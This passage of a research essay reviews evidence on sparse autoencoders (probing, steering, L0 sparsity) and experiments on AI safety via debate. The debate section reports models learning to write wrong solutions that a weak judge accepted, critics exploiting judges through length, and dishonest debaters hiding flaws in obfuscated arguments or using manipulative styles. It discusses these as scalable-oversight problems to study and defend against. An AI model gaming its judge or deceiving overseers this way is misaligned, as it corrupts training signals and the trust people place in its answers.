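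The table gives results for one architecture, BatchTopK, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan while still treating Parisians as French speakers.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
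|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues concluded that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, citing baseline scores of 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But the two scores come from different baselines. The frozen decoder did best at probing but was far behind at editing, while the soft-frozen decoder did best at editing but was further behind at probing. Choosing the best baseline separately for each measure makes the baselines look better than they are, just as reporting only the best of ten versions does for a new method.

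Despite its name, the soft-frozen decoder can also learn directions that partly align with real features. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point *r* can be 0.8*r* + 0.6*f*, where *f* is any direction at right angles to *r*, so it can have a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculated that a soft-frozen latent has almost no chance of pointing exactly along a given feature, but it can still align strongly with one.

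The comparison covered three layers in two models, with two architectures and five frozen variants, and each version was trained three times. The fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. "Match" is therefore too strong, and with only three runs each, the remaining comparisons don't establish equality either. Some of the near ties in editing are also weak evidence of equal performance, because the editing score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at leaving other facts alone. An edit with no effect would therefore score about 0.5, and at layer 19 the trained SAEs scored 0.51 and most of the frozen ones 0.49.

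Their criticism of the probing measure holds up better. Among more than 70,000 latents with random directions, the best single one did almost as well as the best one from a trained SAE. A good score on this measure is therefore very little evidence that an SAE learned the model's concepts. Korznikov and colleagues described their findings as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

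### The architecture that recovered the features

The claim that SAEs recover only 9% of true features comes from the February 2026 preprint by Korznikov and colleagues, which also reported an explained variance of 71%. The ICML version reports 7–9% for three of the four architectures tested. The exception was TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active for every input.

The team created artificial activations with 100 dimensions by combining 3,200 known features, about 20 at a time. It gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, the correct values for two settings that researchers normally have to guess. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43% and the other three SAEs recovered 7–9%. All four explained about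 71% of the variance.

Explained variance alone couldn't distinguish the best architecture from the others. TopK succeeded where the other three failed, so their scores aren't a fair test of SAEs in general. But TopK still missed more than half of the features in the more realistic setting, and like the others it found mainly the common ones.

Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's advantage comes from the simplicity of the artificial data. Their evidence is that, on real activations, partly frozen TopK SAEs came close to fully trained ones, as partly frozen SAEs of the other architectures did. This evidence is weak because it relies on the same measures that the team had just found unable to show whether an SAE has learned the right features. TopK also did best on the team's second artificial dataset, in which the features were correlated. Its average cosine similarity between the true features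 and their closest latents was 0.64 or 0.83, depending on how many latents could be active, while the other architectures ranged from 0.31 to 0.50.

Better recovery on artificial data may not make an SAE more useful. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main tests on Llama 3.1 8B using TopK SAEs, and the probes built on those SAEs still gave no advantage over the baselines.

### Two lessons from a strong baseline

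Marks drew two lessons from cases where a simple baseline turned out to match an SAE. One is that the task was easier than people had thought, so the SAE's earlier success is weaker evidence for SAEs. The other is that interpretability as a whole has fewer uses than people had thought, because it beats the alternatives on fewer tasks.

How much weight each lesson deserves depends on the baseline. In an exercise where teams had to discover a model's hidden objective, searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs. Marks took this almost entirely as a sign that interpretability is less necessary, since the search doesn't look inside the model. He treated the ChatGPT dataset differently because the researchers there had examined what a linear probe responded to, which is arguably interpretability too. That result mostly favored another interpretability technique over SAEs.

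By the same reasoning, a probe used only as a classifier doesn't count as interpretability. Most of the SAE losses that Kantamneni and colleagues reported were to classifiers of this kind. If Marks is right, a team that responds by replacing SAEs with another way of breaking activations into concepts may have learned too little from those losses, because the replacement would have to compete with the same kind of classifier.

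Another participant in the discussion agreed with both lessons but thought the competing methods might become less effective. Methods that look only at a model's inputs and outputs can explain much of what models do today, but they may not work as well in future. This is a reason to keep some interpretability research going and to look for problems that the simpler methods already find difficult. It isn't a reason to prefer SAEs over other interpretability methods.

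### When losing to a baseline is no reason to drop a method

A baseline that needs labels is irrelevant when nobody can get them. This exception is narrow, because Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes had no advantage on average even with very few labelled examples. However, they used those labels to choose the latents. Someone with no labels would have to read descriptions of the latents and judge which to keep, which Marks considers a fair test of interpretability. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar on three of the datasets with altered test texts. They had a language model rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions seemed. Keeping only the top-ranked latent improved the AUROC by 0.024 on one dataset and 0.052 on another, far less than the SAE probes had lost on the altered texts.

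A weaker method can also be worth keeping if it makes different mistakes. Suppose a probe catches 95% of harmful requests and an SAE detector catches 85%, each with false alarms on 1% of harmless ones. If their mistakes are independent, flagging every request that either one flags will catch 99.25% of harmful requests, with false alarms on about 2% of harmless ones. If the SAE detector misses everything the probe misses, adding it will only increase the false alarms. The right baseline for the combination is the probe alone, set to allow 2% false alarms. The quiver of arrows test couldn't detect this benefit, because it used one chosen method for each dataset and never combined answers from several.

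Kantamneni and colleagues did find a case where the two methods made different mistakes. They had three language models judge 1,000 sentences from CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, and the majority vote disagreed with a quarter of the labels. Taking that vote as correct, a single SAE latent was about as accurate overall as a logistic regression trained on the original labels, and considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences. Part of that lead may come simply from disagreeing with the labels more often, since random guessing would be right on half of the mislabelled sentences. But random guessing would have done much worse on the rest, while the latent's overall accuracy was close to the regression's. Someone checking a dataset for bad labels could reasonably use both methods.

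Exploration needs a different comparison. Kantamneni and Engels eventually reproduced their SAE discoveries with ordinary probes, but they found the work considerably easier with SAEs, partly because public websites already had descriptions of the latents. They also suspected that their probe technique would miss a flaw if it were only the second or third most important pattern in a dataset, whereas an SAE lists many patterns separately. They suggested that SAEs might do better on a benchmark that required people to do a lot of this work in a short time. The baseline would be whatever else an investigator could use in the same number of hours, including asking a language model to look for problems.

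## Whether the fault lies in the method or in one version of it

Even when an SAE clearly loses a fair comparison, the result doesn't show what went wrong. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, made the general point in the early twentieth century that an experiment never tests one hypothesis alone, because its prediction also rests on assumptions about the instruments, the setup and other theories. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but the failure doesn't reveal which.

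Suppose a researcher turns up an SAE latent labeled "baseball" and expects fluent text about baseball. This will work only if the model represents baseball as a direction at that layer, the SAE has learned that direction, the label is right, the direction affects what the model writes, the researcher has turned it up by a suitable amount, and whoever scores the text recognizes baseball in it. A failed test may look the same whether the model has no such direction, in which case no SAE can find one, or the label is wrong, in which case someone can correct it and keep the same SAE.

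People can therefore accept the same result and reasonably blame different things. Suppose a test succeeds only if the method and the implementation are both sound. Someone was 80% confident in the method and 50% confident in the implementation. After a failure, their confidence in the method should be

(0.8 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.67

and their confidence in the implementation should fall to about 17%. Someone who had trusted the implementation more than the method would draw the opposite conclusion.

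### Checks that can locate the fault

One way to settle such a disagreement is to run the method on artificial data with known features, and to include an ideal version built by hand from those features. The method is at fault if even the ideal version fails, and the training is at fault if only the trained version fails. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides data for such tests, with 16,384 known features packed into 768 dimensions and about two-thirds of the features arranged in hierarchies. If artificial data are simpler than a real model's activations, a failure on them is more informative than a success.

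Researchers can also replace one component and keep everything else the same. If a new way of choosing latents doubles the score with the same SAE, the old way was part of the problem.

When several implementations of a method fail to about the same degree, the fault is more likely to lie in something they share. This counts against the method only if the implementations differ in other ways. If one team trained five architectures on the same text and the same layer, the text or the layer could be at fault instead.

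A mathematical argument, unlike an experiment, can cover versions of a method that nobody has built. For example, if the training loss of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is lower for a wrong dictionary than for the right one, more thorough training will lead the SAE further from the right one.

Before trying to repair a method, its defenders can also state which score should rise, on which test, and by how much. Without such a prediction, almost any result can pass as progress.

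### What AxBench measured

AxBench, the source of the negative steering result that the DeepMind team cited, is a good case for these checks because other teams have since changed parts of it. Wu and colleagues used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. They took the concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope latents on Neuronpedia, a public website, so every concept had a latent that supposedly represented it. For methods that learn from labelled examples, they provided 144 texts per concept, half of which expressed it.

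To test steering, they gave the model ten ordinary instructions for each concept and pushed its activations towards the concept at 14 different strengths. They used five instructions to choose the best strength and the other five to score it. Another language model acted as judge, rating each response from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

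score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but if any rating is 0, the score is 0. A response that mentions baseball in every line but makes no sense therefore scores 0.

Prompting, which tells the model to include the concept, had the best average steering score, 0.894. LoRA, which finetunes a small set of added weights, scored 0.615. ReFT-r1, a new method from Wu and colleagues that learns one direction per concept from labelled texts, scored 0.543. The difference between the average activations with and without the concept scored 0.239, and SAEs scored 0.165. Linear probes beat SAEs at detection, but steering with a probe's direction scored lower than SAEs, at 0.098.

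AxBench tested a variant of the SAE method that changed only how it chose the latent for each concept. The variant used the example texts to pick the latent that best detected the concept, instead of relying on Neuronpedia labels. The AUROC for detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, which closed about nine-tenths of the gap to the linear probe's 0.940. Most of the detection shortfall therefore came from the choice of latent, since the dictionary contained much better ones. But the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157, so finding latents that detect the concept wasn't enough to improve steering.

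Wu and colleagues blamed the labels for some of the poor performance. An automatic process writes these labels, which often describe particular words and miss broader ideas. A wrong label hurts the SAE's performance but not that of the competing methods, because they learn from texts written to fit the label.

### Choosing latents by their effect

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argues that many latents detect something in the input without having much useful effect on the output. One such latent responded strongly to the word "primary", but turning it up moderately had no visible effect, and turning it up further made the model repeat the word "school". Turning up another latent, associated with the word "hair", produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

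To tell such latents apart, they first found the 20 tokens that each latent's direction would most promote if the model turned it straight into a prediction. They then gave the model the neutral opening "In my experience," turned the latent up, and looked for the highest-ranked of those 20 tokens in the model's new prediction. The latent's output score is approximately

output score ≈ (1 − r/V) × p

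where *p* is that token's probability, *r* is its rank and *V* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The exact score subtracts the same quantity without steering, which is close to zero for a neutral opening. This takes about six seconds per latent and needs no labelled texts.

They reran the AxBench steering test on Gemma 2 9B with the same pairs of concepts and latents, first with every latent and then with only those with output scores above a chosen threshold. The scores for the other methods in this table come from AxBench.

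| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| SAE, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun with every latent | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues reported an improvement of two to three times, but they were comparing their filtered scores with AxBench's original ones. In their own rerun, the layer 31 score was already 0.387 before filtering, up from AxBench's 0.140. They suggested that this might reflect different instructions or an unstable judge. They had drawn new instructions and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, while AxBench had used an OpenAI model. Compared with the unfiltered rerun, filtering raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31.

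By the same comparison, filtering closed about 82% of the gap to LoRA at layer 20 and 43% at layer 31. It closed only 32% and 12% of the gap to prompting at those layers, and prompting still scored about twice as high. These figures are rough because the new judge might also have given LoRA and prompting higher scores. They suggest that SAEs became competitive with some supervised methods, so Arad and colleagues are too generous when they describe SAE steering as matching existing supervised methods in the abstract of the published version.

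The filtered average also leaves out every concept whose latent failed the filter, whereas Wu and colleagues scored prompting and LoRA on all 500 concepts. In a wider sample of latents, Arad and colleagues found that even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60%, so the latent for a concept someone wants to steer towards may be among those removed.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried to fix the labels as well. They ran posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums through Gemma 2 9B and matched latents to the tags users had given the posts. A latent that was active mainly in posts tagged "baseball" got the label "baseball". Steering with these latents scored close to LoRA on several forums. Dropping the output score made only a modest difference, so most of the gain came from matching latents to tags that people use.

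Prompting stayed ahead, and its score rose too, possibly because the model understood the simpler labels better. But the gap between SAEs and prompting mostly closed on the rating for including the concept, which suggests that much of the remaining gap was in fluency and following instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" to the model. If they are right, part of the gap comes from a limit of steering in general, and a better SAE wouldn't remove it. Like Arad and colleagues, they tested only concepts for which they had found a good latent.

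### Ninety other SAEs

These repairs used existing Gemma Scope SAEs, so they can't show whether other SAEs would have done better from the start. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs across three models, five architectures and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 active latents per token to about 820. Changing the architecture made little difference. Without any selection of latents, the average steering score for each architecture on each model was between 0.11 and 0.19, close to AxBench's 0.165.

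When Wang and colleagues used the output score of Arad and colleagues to choose latents in their new SAEs, average scores rose by 70% to 80%. This is good evidence that choosing latents this way helps, because a different team found the improvement, partly on a model that Arad and colleagues hadn't used. Wang and colleagues' own selection rule, based on how much a latent changes the model's confidence in its next token, raised the averages further, to between 0.29 and 0.40. Those figures are probably somewhat high, since the team tried several groups of latents for each SAE and kept the best. Even so, they are well below prompting's scores of about 0.7 to 1.1 on the Gemma models in AxBench.

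Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether SAEs with more interpretable latents are better for steering. They scored interpretability by how well an automatically generated description of each latent predicted its activity. They compared these scores with steering scores using Kendall's τ, which is roughly the share of pairs of SAEs that both scores rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. τ was 0.30, so the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering about 65% of the time. When they selected latents with their own rule, τ fell to 0.08, which was not significantly different from zero.

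A team that hopes to fix steering by making latents easier to describe is probably working on the wrong component. The interpretability measure may also be part of the problem, because Heap and colleagues found that similar automatic scores often failed to distinguish trained models from random ones.

Other work points to the selection of latents as a weak component. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour are often not the best ones for steering towards it. But choosing latents by their effects can go wrong too. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the latents whose removal changes a model most often only rebuild a single dominant component of its activations, and they tend to differ from one training run to the next. This paper, too, proposes a better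 way of choosing latents, without retraining.

### SAEs that are too sparse

A more basic explanation for SAE failures is that people have trained most SAEs with the wrong setting. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, studied L0, the average number of latents active on each token. Researchers usually treat L0 as a matter of preference, in which a lower value gives a simpler description and a higher value a more accurate copy. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argued that there is a correct value, and that an SAE below it learns the wrong latents. (Garriga-Alonso also wrote the post that called the reaction against SAEs an overcorrection.)

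Suppose, for example, that among 100 tokens, 30 contain only concept A, 30 contain only concept B, and 40 contain both. Each concept adds 1 along its own axis, and the SAE may use only one latent per token. A correct dictionary has one latent for A and one for B. It reconstructs the first 60 tokens exactly but misses one concept in each of the other 40, for a total squared error of 40. If the latent for B is replaced with one that points halfway between A and B, the SAE reconstructs the 40 mixed tokens exactly and errs only on the 30 tokens with B alone. Its best reconstruction of those tokens contains half of each concept, which gives a squared error of 0.5 per token. The total error falls to 15, so training favours the wrong dictionary.

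If the SAE may use two latents per token, the same loss is now lower for the correct dictionary, which has no error. The wrong one still has an error of 15, because a latent can't take a negative value to cancel the unwanted part of A.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found this pattern in artificial data with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned all the features correctly. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an ideal SAE built from the true features had an error of 4.88. Researchers commonly compare SAEs by reconstruction at equal sparsity, which here would lead them to reject the correct one. Setting L0 too high did less harm because many latents were still correct, while setting it too low made every latent wrong.

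This is close to a proof that the loss can't work as intended, but only for SAEs whose L0 is too low. It is an argument against a common setting, and the success at the correct L0 counts in favour of the method. However, real models may have no single correct L0. At an L0 of 750 on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, some latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed.

To estimate the right L0 for real models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how strongly a typical inactive latent's direction overlaps with the model's activations. The overlap should be small if each latent represents one concept. This measure pointed to an L0 of roughly 200 on two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one layer of Llama 3.2 1B. Most SAEs on Neuronpedia with a listed L0 had a value below 100. The claim that most commonly used SAEs are too sparse is therefore plausible, but it extrapolates from three layers of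 two small models.

The explanation fits some earlier failures better than others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested their SAEs on the probing tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues, and performance peaked near the L0 their measure indicated. Excessive sparsity may therefore have made SAEs somewhat less accurate in the original study. But this experiment compared SAEs only with one another, so it doesn't show that the right L0 would have let them match ordinary probes.

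For steering, the explanation looks weak. Jørgensen and Hansen got scores close to LoRA's with SAEs that had an L0 of only about 10, and less sparse SAEs did about equally well. The explanation also doesn't account for the failures on artificial data that Korznikov and colleagues reported, because those SAEs already had the correct number of active latents. The right L0 may therefore be necessary but not sufficient. The artificial data contained many overlapping features, which made the problem far harder than one with 50 features that don't overlap.

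Nobody seems to have repeated one of the comparisons the method lost, correcting only L0 and keeping the original baseline. That would be the most direct test of the explanation.

### DeepMind's own explanations

Smith and colleagues considered four explanations for why their sparse probes handled unfamiliar harmful requests worse than a linear probe did.

| Possible explanation | What would follow |
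|---|---|
| Harmful intent isn't a simple combination of a few concepts | SAEs may be unsuited to such properties, or the label may be too vague |
| The SAE learned the relevant concepts, but not cleanly | Better training might help |
| The dictionary lacks some of the relevant directions | Better training might help |
| The dictionary represents accidental patterns as well as real ones | Removing the accidental latents might help |

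The team guessed that several of these explanations were true at once. The linear probe's nearly perfect score on unfamiliar prompts would be hard to explain if the label were vague. The SAE's reconstruction had lost relevant information, which would fit with missing directions. Removing accidental latents seemed unlikely to help much, because the team had already removed many accidental patterns from the data.

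The team also tried to repair the SAE in two ways. It suspected that all the latents were "already taken" by concepts from ordinary text, so it reset some of them before finetuning on chats. It also added the prompts used to train the probes to the SAE's training data. Neither change made a significant difference. If the SAE had failed mainly because it had seen too few harmful requests, adding those prompts should have helped, although noise in the experiment could have hidden a small improvement.

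An ideal version of the detector could separate these explanations further. A researcher could train a linear probe for each simpler concept, such as danger or violence, and combine a few of the probes into a detector of harmful intent. If this detector worked well on unfamiliar prompts, harmful intent would be a simple combination of those concepts, and the fault would probably lie in the SAE's dictionary. If it failed, a cleaner dictionary of the same concepts probably wouldn't help.

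Smith and colleagues wrote that it is "extremely hard to distinguish between fundamental issues and fixable issues", and they declined to predict which flaws future SAEs would still have. This uncertainty is a good reason not to conclude that the method cannot work, but a weaker reason to keep funding it at the same level, because people could say the same about almost any method that has failed.

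### When to stop blaming the implementation

After a failure, the fault could lie in the architecture, the sparsity, the labels, or the choice of latents, and a team could spend years testing such explanations. Each may be reasonable, and some have turned out to be right, but accepting all of them makes the method impossible to refute.

How much a failed repair should lower confidence in a method depends on how likely its defenders thought the repair was to work. If someone is 80% confident that a method is sound and thinks that, if it is, each repair has an independent 50% chance of fixing the problem, their confidence should fall to 67% after one failed repair, 50% after two and 20% after four. If they had given each repair only a 10% chance, four failures would leave them 72% confident. Expecting little from each repair keeps their confidence high, but it also gives them little reason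 to try the next one.

A repair should therefore begin with a named fault and a predicted gain on a downstream task. Smith and colleagues recommended finding the cause of a known problem and checking that a change reduces it, and they gave Matryoshka SAEs as a promising example. The downstream score needs a separate check, because a repair can remove the flaw without improving the score if the flaw wasn't what limited the method.

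Defenders of a method should stop blaming one version of it when researchers have fixed the faults that the defenders themselves considered most important, confirmed that the fixes worked, and still fallen clearly short of the predicted gains. The repairs should cover different components, and more than one team should have tried them. A fault that someone names only after the latest failure deserves one test with a prediction made in advance, but the earlier failed repairs should still count against the method.

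By this standard, defenders of SAE steering were partly right to blame the implementation. Two teams got better results by choosing latents differently, and a third confirmed one of those changes on new SAEs. Anyone who dismissed SAE steering because of the original AxBench scores went too far. But with these changes, SAEs match only some finetuning methods, and only for concepts that have a suitable latent. Defenders who expect SAEs to match prompting should say which further change would achieve it.

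The defence is weaker for detecting known concepts when good labels are available, because neither DeepMind's retraining nor the second architecture that Kantamneni and colleagues tried gave SAEs an advantage over ordinary probes. The best remaining defence is that the SAEs had the wrong L0, which is easy to test on the existing probing tasks. If SAEs with an L0 near 200 still lose to linear probes there, researchers should stop blaming the implementation for the poor results in that use.

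## Two methods that failed early tests for different reasons

Researchers still don't fully know whether sparse autoencoders failed because of the method itself or because of particular versions of it. Later work has come closer to answering that question for two other alignment methods, debate and contrast-consistent search. In debate, two AI systems argue and a weaker judge decides who is right. Debate did badly in experiments published in 2022, but did better when researchers changed the debaters and the test. Contrast-consistent search is meant to find what a model believes without using labels. Its flaw was in its objective, the quantity that training minimizes, so a better implementation could not fix it.

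### Debate about stories the judge could read

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using debate to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two agents take turns making short statements, and a person decides which agent gave more true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, so each agent has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

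*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested a very simple form of debate with people in every role. Experienced writers read science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a tempting wrong one, each in at most 500 characters plus one to three short quotes. Then 194 online workers chose between the two answers, with 90 seconds to look through the story.

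The quotes helped workers answer correctly, but the arguments added nothing. On the roughly half of questions with the most tempting wrong answers, workers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the story and the quotes, and 71.7% when they also saw the arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions.

One possible reason was that neither writer had seen the other's argument, so neither could rebut it. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tried to fix this by hiring writers to rebut the existing arguments. They also selected the 16 best of 32 judges and allowed up to five minutes per judgement. Judges with the story and quotes were right 74.8% of the time, and those who also read the arguments and counter-arguments were right 72.2% of the time. The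 difference wasn't statistically significant, but adding counter-arguments clearly hadn't improved accuracy as hoped.

### Debate about stories the judge could not read

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran the next experiments, reported in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They recruited 19 people, mostly from New York University's debate team, as debaters and judges. The judge could not see the story, only what the debaters wrote and the quotes they chose from it, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop.

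One study compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge talks to one expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate had no advantage, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at arguing for the wrong answer. When it did so as a consultant, judges were still right 87% of the time, compared with 60% for dishonest human consultants.

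*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported a positive result with AI debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model that hadn't read the story picked the most persuasive. In consultancy, persuasiveness helped liars most, and judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because persuasiveness helped debaters more when they were defending the right answer.

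| Experiment | Turns | Judge's access to the story | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy without debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers, 2022 | 1 | 90 seconds | 71.7% | 73.3% with quotes |
| Human writers, 2022 | 2 | Up to 5 minutes | 72.2% | 74.8% with quotes |
| Human debaters, 2023 | 2.7 on average | Quotes only | 84% | 74% with one expert |
| GPT-4 debaters, 2023 | 3.8 on average | Quotes only | 78% | 80% with one expert |
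| GPT-4-Turbo debaters, human judges, 2024 | 3 | Quotes only | 88% | 78% with one expert, 60% with no help |
| GPT-4-Turbo debaters, model judges, 2024 | 3 | Quotes only | 76% | 54% with one expert, 48% with no help |

The accuracies from different years aren't directly comparable, as Michael and colleagues warned, because the questions and judges also changed. But comparisons within the studies are enough to rule out some explanations.

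Extra turns probably didn't make the difference. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, model judges did best after only one or two rounds. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen et al., 2024) also found that judges were equally accurate with one turn and two. Letting the judge ask questions doesn't explain the difference either, since human judges in the 2024 study did equally well whether or not they could take part.

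Skill mattered, at least for AI debaters. A lack of skill is a less convincing explanation for the 2022 failures, because two people rated a sample of those arguments above 7 out of 10 on average.

That leaves access to the text as the most likely explanation. A judge who can skim the story and read well-chosen quotes already has most of what a short debate could provide, while a judge who can't see the story has almost nothing else to go on. Khan and colleagues also found that model judges were much more accurate when debaters could present only quotes than when they could add arguments, which matches the 2022 finding that quotes helped and arguments didn't. Much of the later success may therefore come from having two opponents search a long text for evidence. This is useful, but it is a narrower achievement than showing that a judge can follow an argument to the truth, so the later results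 partly reflect improvements to debate and partly an easier test of it.

### Arguments with flaws that nobody can find

A separate objection to debate predates these experiments. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) had people debate physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

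Barnes and Christiano illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Fast tests show that it isn't prime but don't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to show that it has no prime factors picks some number X and claims first that there is no prime factor below X, then that there is none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but would have to factor the number to know which. Barnes and Christiano didn't think this particular trick would fool a judge. The physics arguments were harder to dismiss, because honest arguments on the same questions were also long and dependent on every step being right.

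Checking steps at random is little help. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, a judge who checks 20 of them has a 2% chance of finding it. Letting the honest debater demand that the judge reject any long argument doesn't work either, because a dishonest debater could make the same demand about a correct one.

This undermined an important theoretical result. Irving and colleagues had shown that a judge with limited computing power could, in principle, settle very complex questions by following one branch of a debate. But they assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power and could therefore always find the flawed branch. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when the debaters' computing power is limited, people can trust roughly the conclusions that the debaters could have checked themselves.

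The experiments on stories don't resolve this objection. A few quotes could usually settle the questions about the stories, and Michael and colleagues reported that obfuscated arguments weren't a significant problem in their debates.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposed new rules that make the dishonest debater find the error. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. In the RSA example, the estimator can give both claims low probabilities. The prover can't reliably say which probability is wrong without knowing the factors, so it gains nothing on average.

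But some honest arguments also lose. Suppose a conclusion needs all 20 of its subclaims to be true, and they are, but the estimator gives each one only a 90% probability. If the subclaims are independent, the conclusion's probability is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If the conclusion needs only a majority of the 20, the same estimates put it above 99.99%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument like the second one stable, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities don't change the conclusion's probability much. They proved that an honest prover can win if it can find a stable argument, and that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover even when the argument is unstable.

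This is a real advance in safety, but it only partly solves the original problem, because Barnes and Christiano wanted to tell honest fragile arguments from dishonest ones and the new rules reject both. The loss depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, which nobody knows. The July 2026 version corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability incorrectly.

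### Tests of debate up to 2026

Supervising a more capable AI system often means judging an answer when the evidence is visible but hard to assess. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) therefore added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate beat consultancy on every task when they assigned the consultant a side at random. But when the debaters had no private information, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

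In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave the judge a coding or logic problem, a stronger model's answer, and a critic's opinion of that answer. Compared with hearing only from the model that wrote the answer, this raised the F1 score, averaged over right and wrong answers, by 7 to 16 percentage points on three of five pairs of models. On those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said instead of just summarizing it. Five pairs are too few to establish this pattern as a general rule. Rebuttals again made no measurable difference, so nearly all the improvement came from a single critique.

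These experiments used debate to get better verdicts from trained models, but its original purpose was to train them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When they also trained the model to criticize solutions, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

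The gain in peak accuracy is small, but the stability may matter more, because without true answers nobody would know when to stop training. The stability depended on limiting each critique to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, and Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably produces this kind of exploitation by default.

Results with human judges are also positive but modest. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on unfamiliar scientific topics and arranged for about half to start with a false belief. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from one expert didn't help. Since there were only two answers to choose from, 57.6% is not far above guessing. Results with AI judges were inconsistent. One model improved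 from about 85% to 90%, and another fell from about 85% to 79%, though the drop wasn't statistically significant. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that manipulative styles of argument shifted human judges' verdicts by 8.6 percentage points on average.

Debate has therefore done much better than the 2022 results suggested, but only under particular conditions. Nobody has shown that it works on the long, hard-to-check arguments that worried Barnes and Christiano.

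### Looking for beliefs without labels

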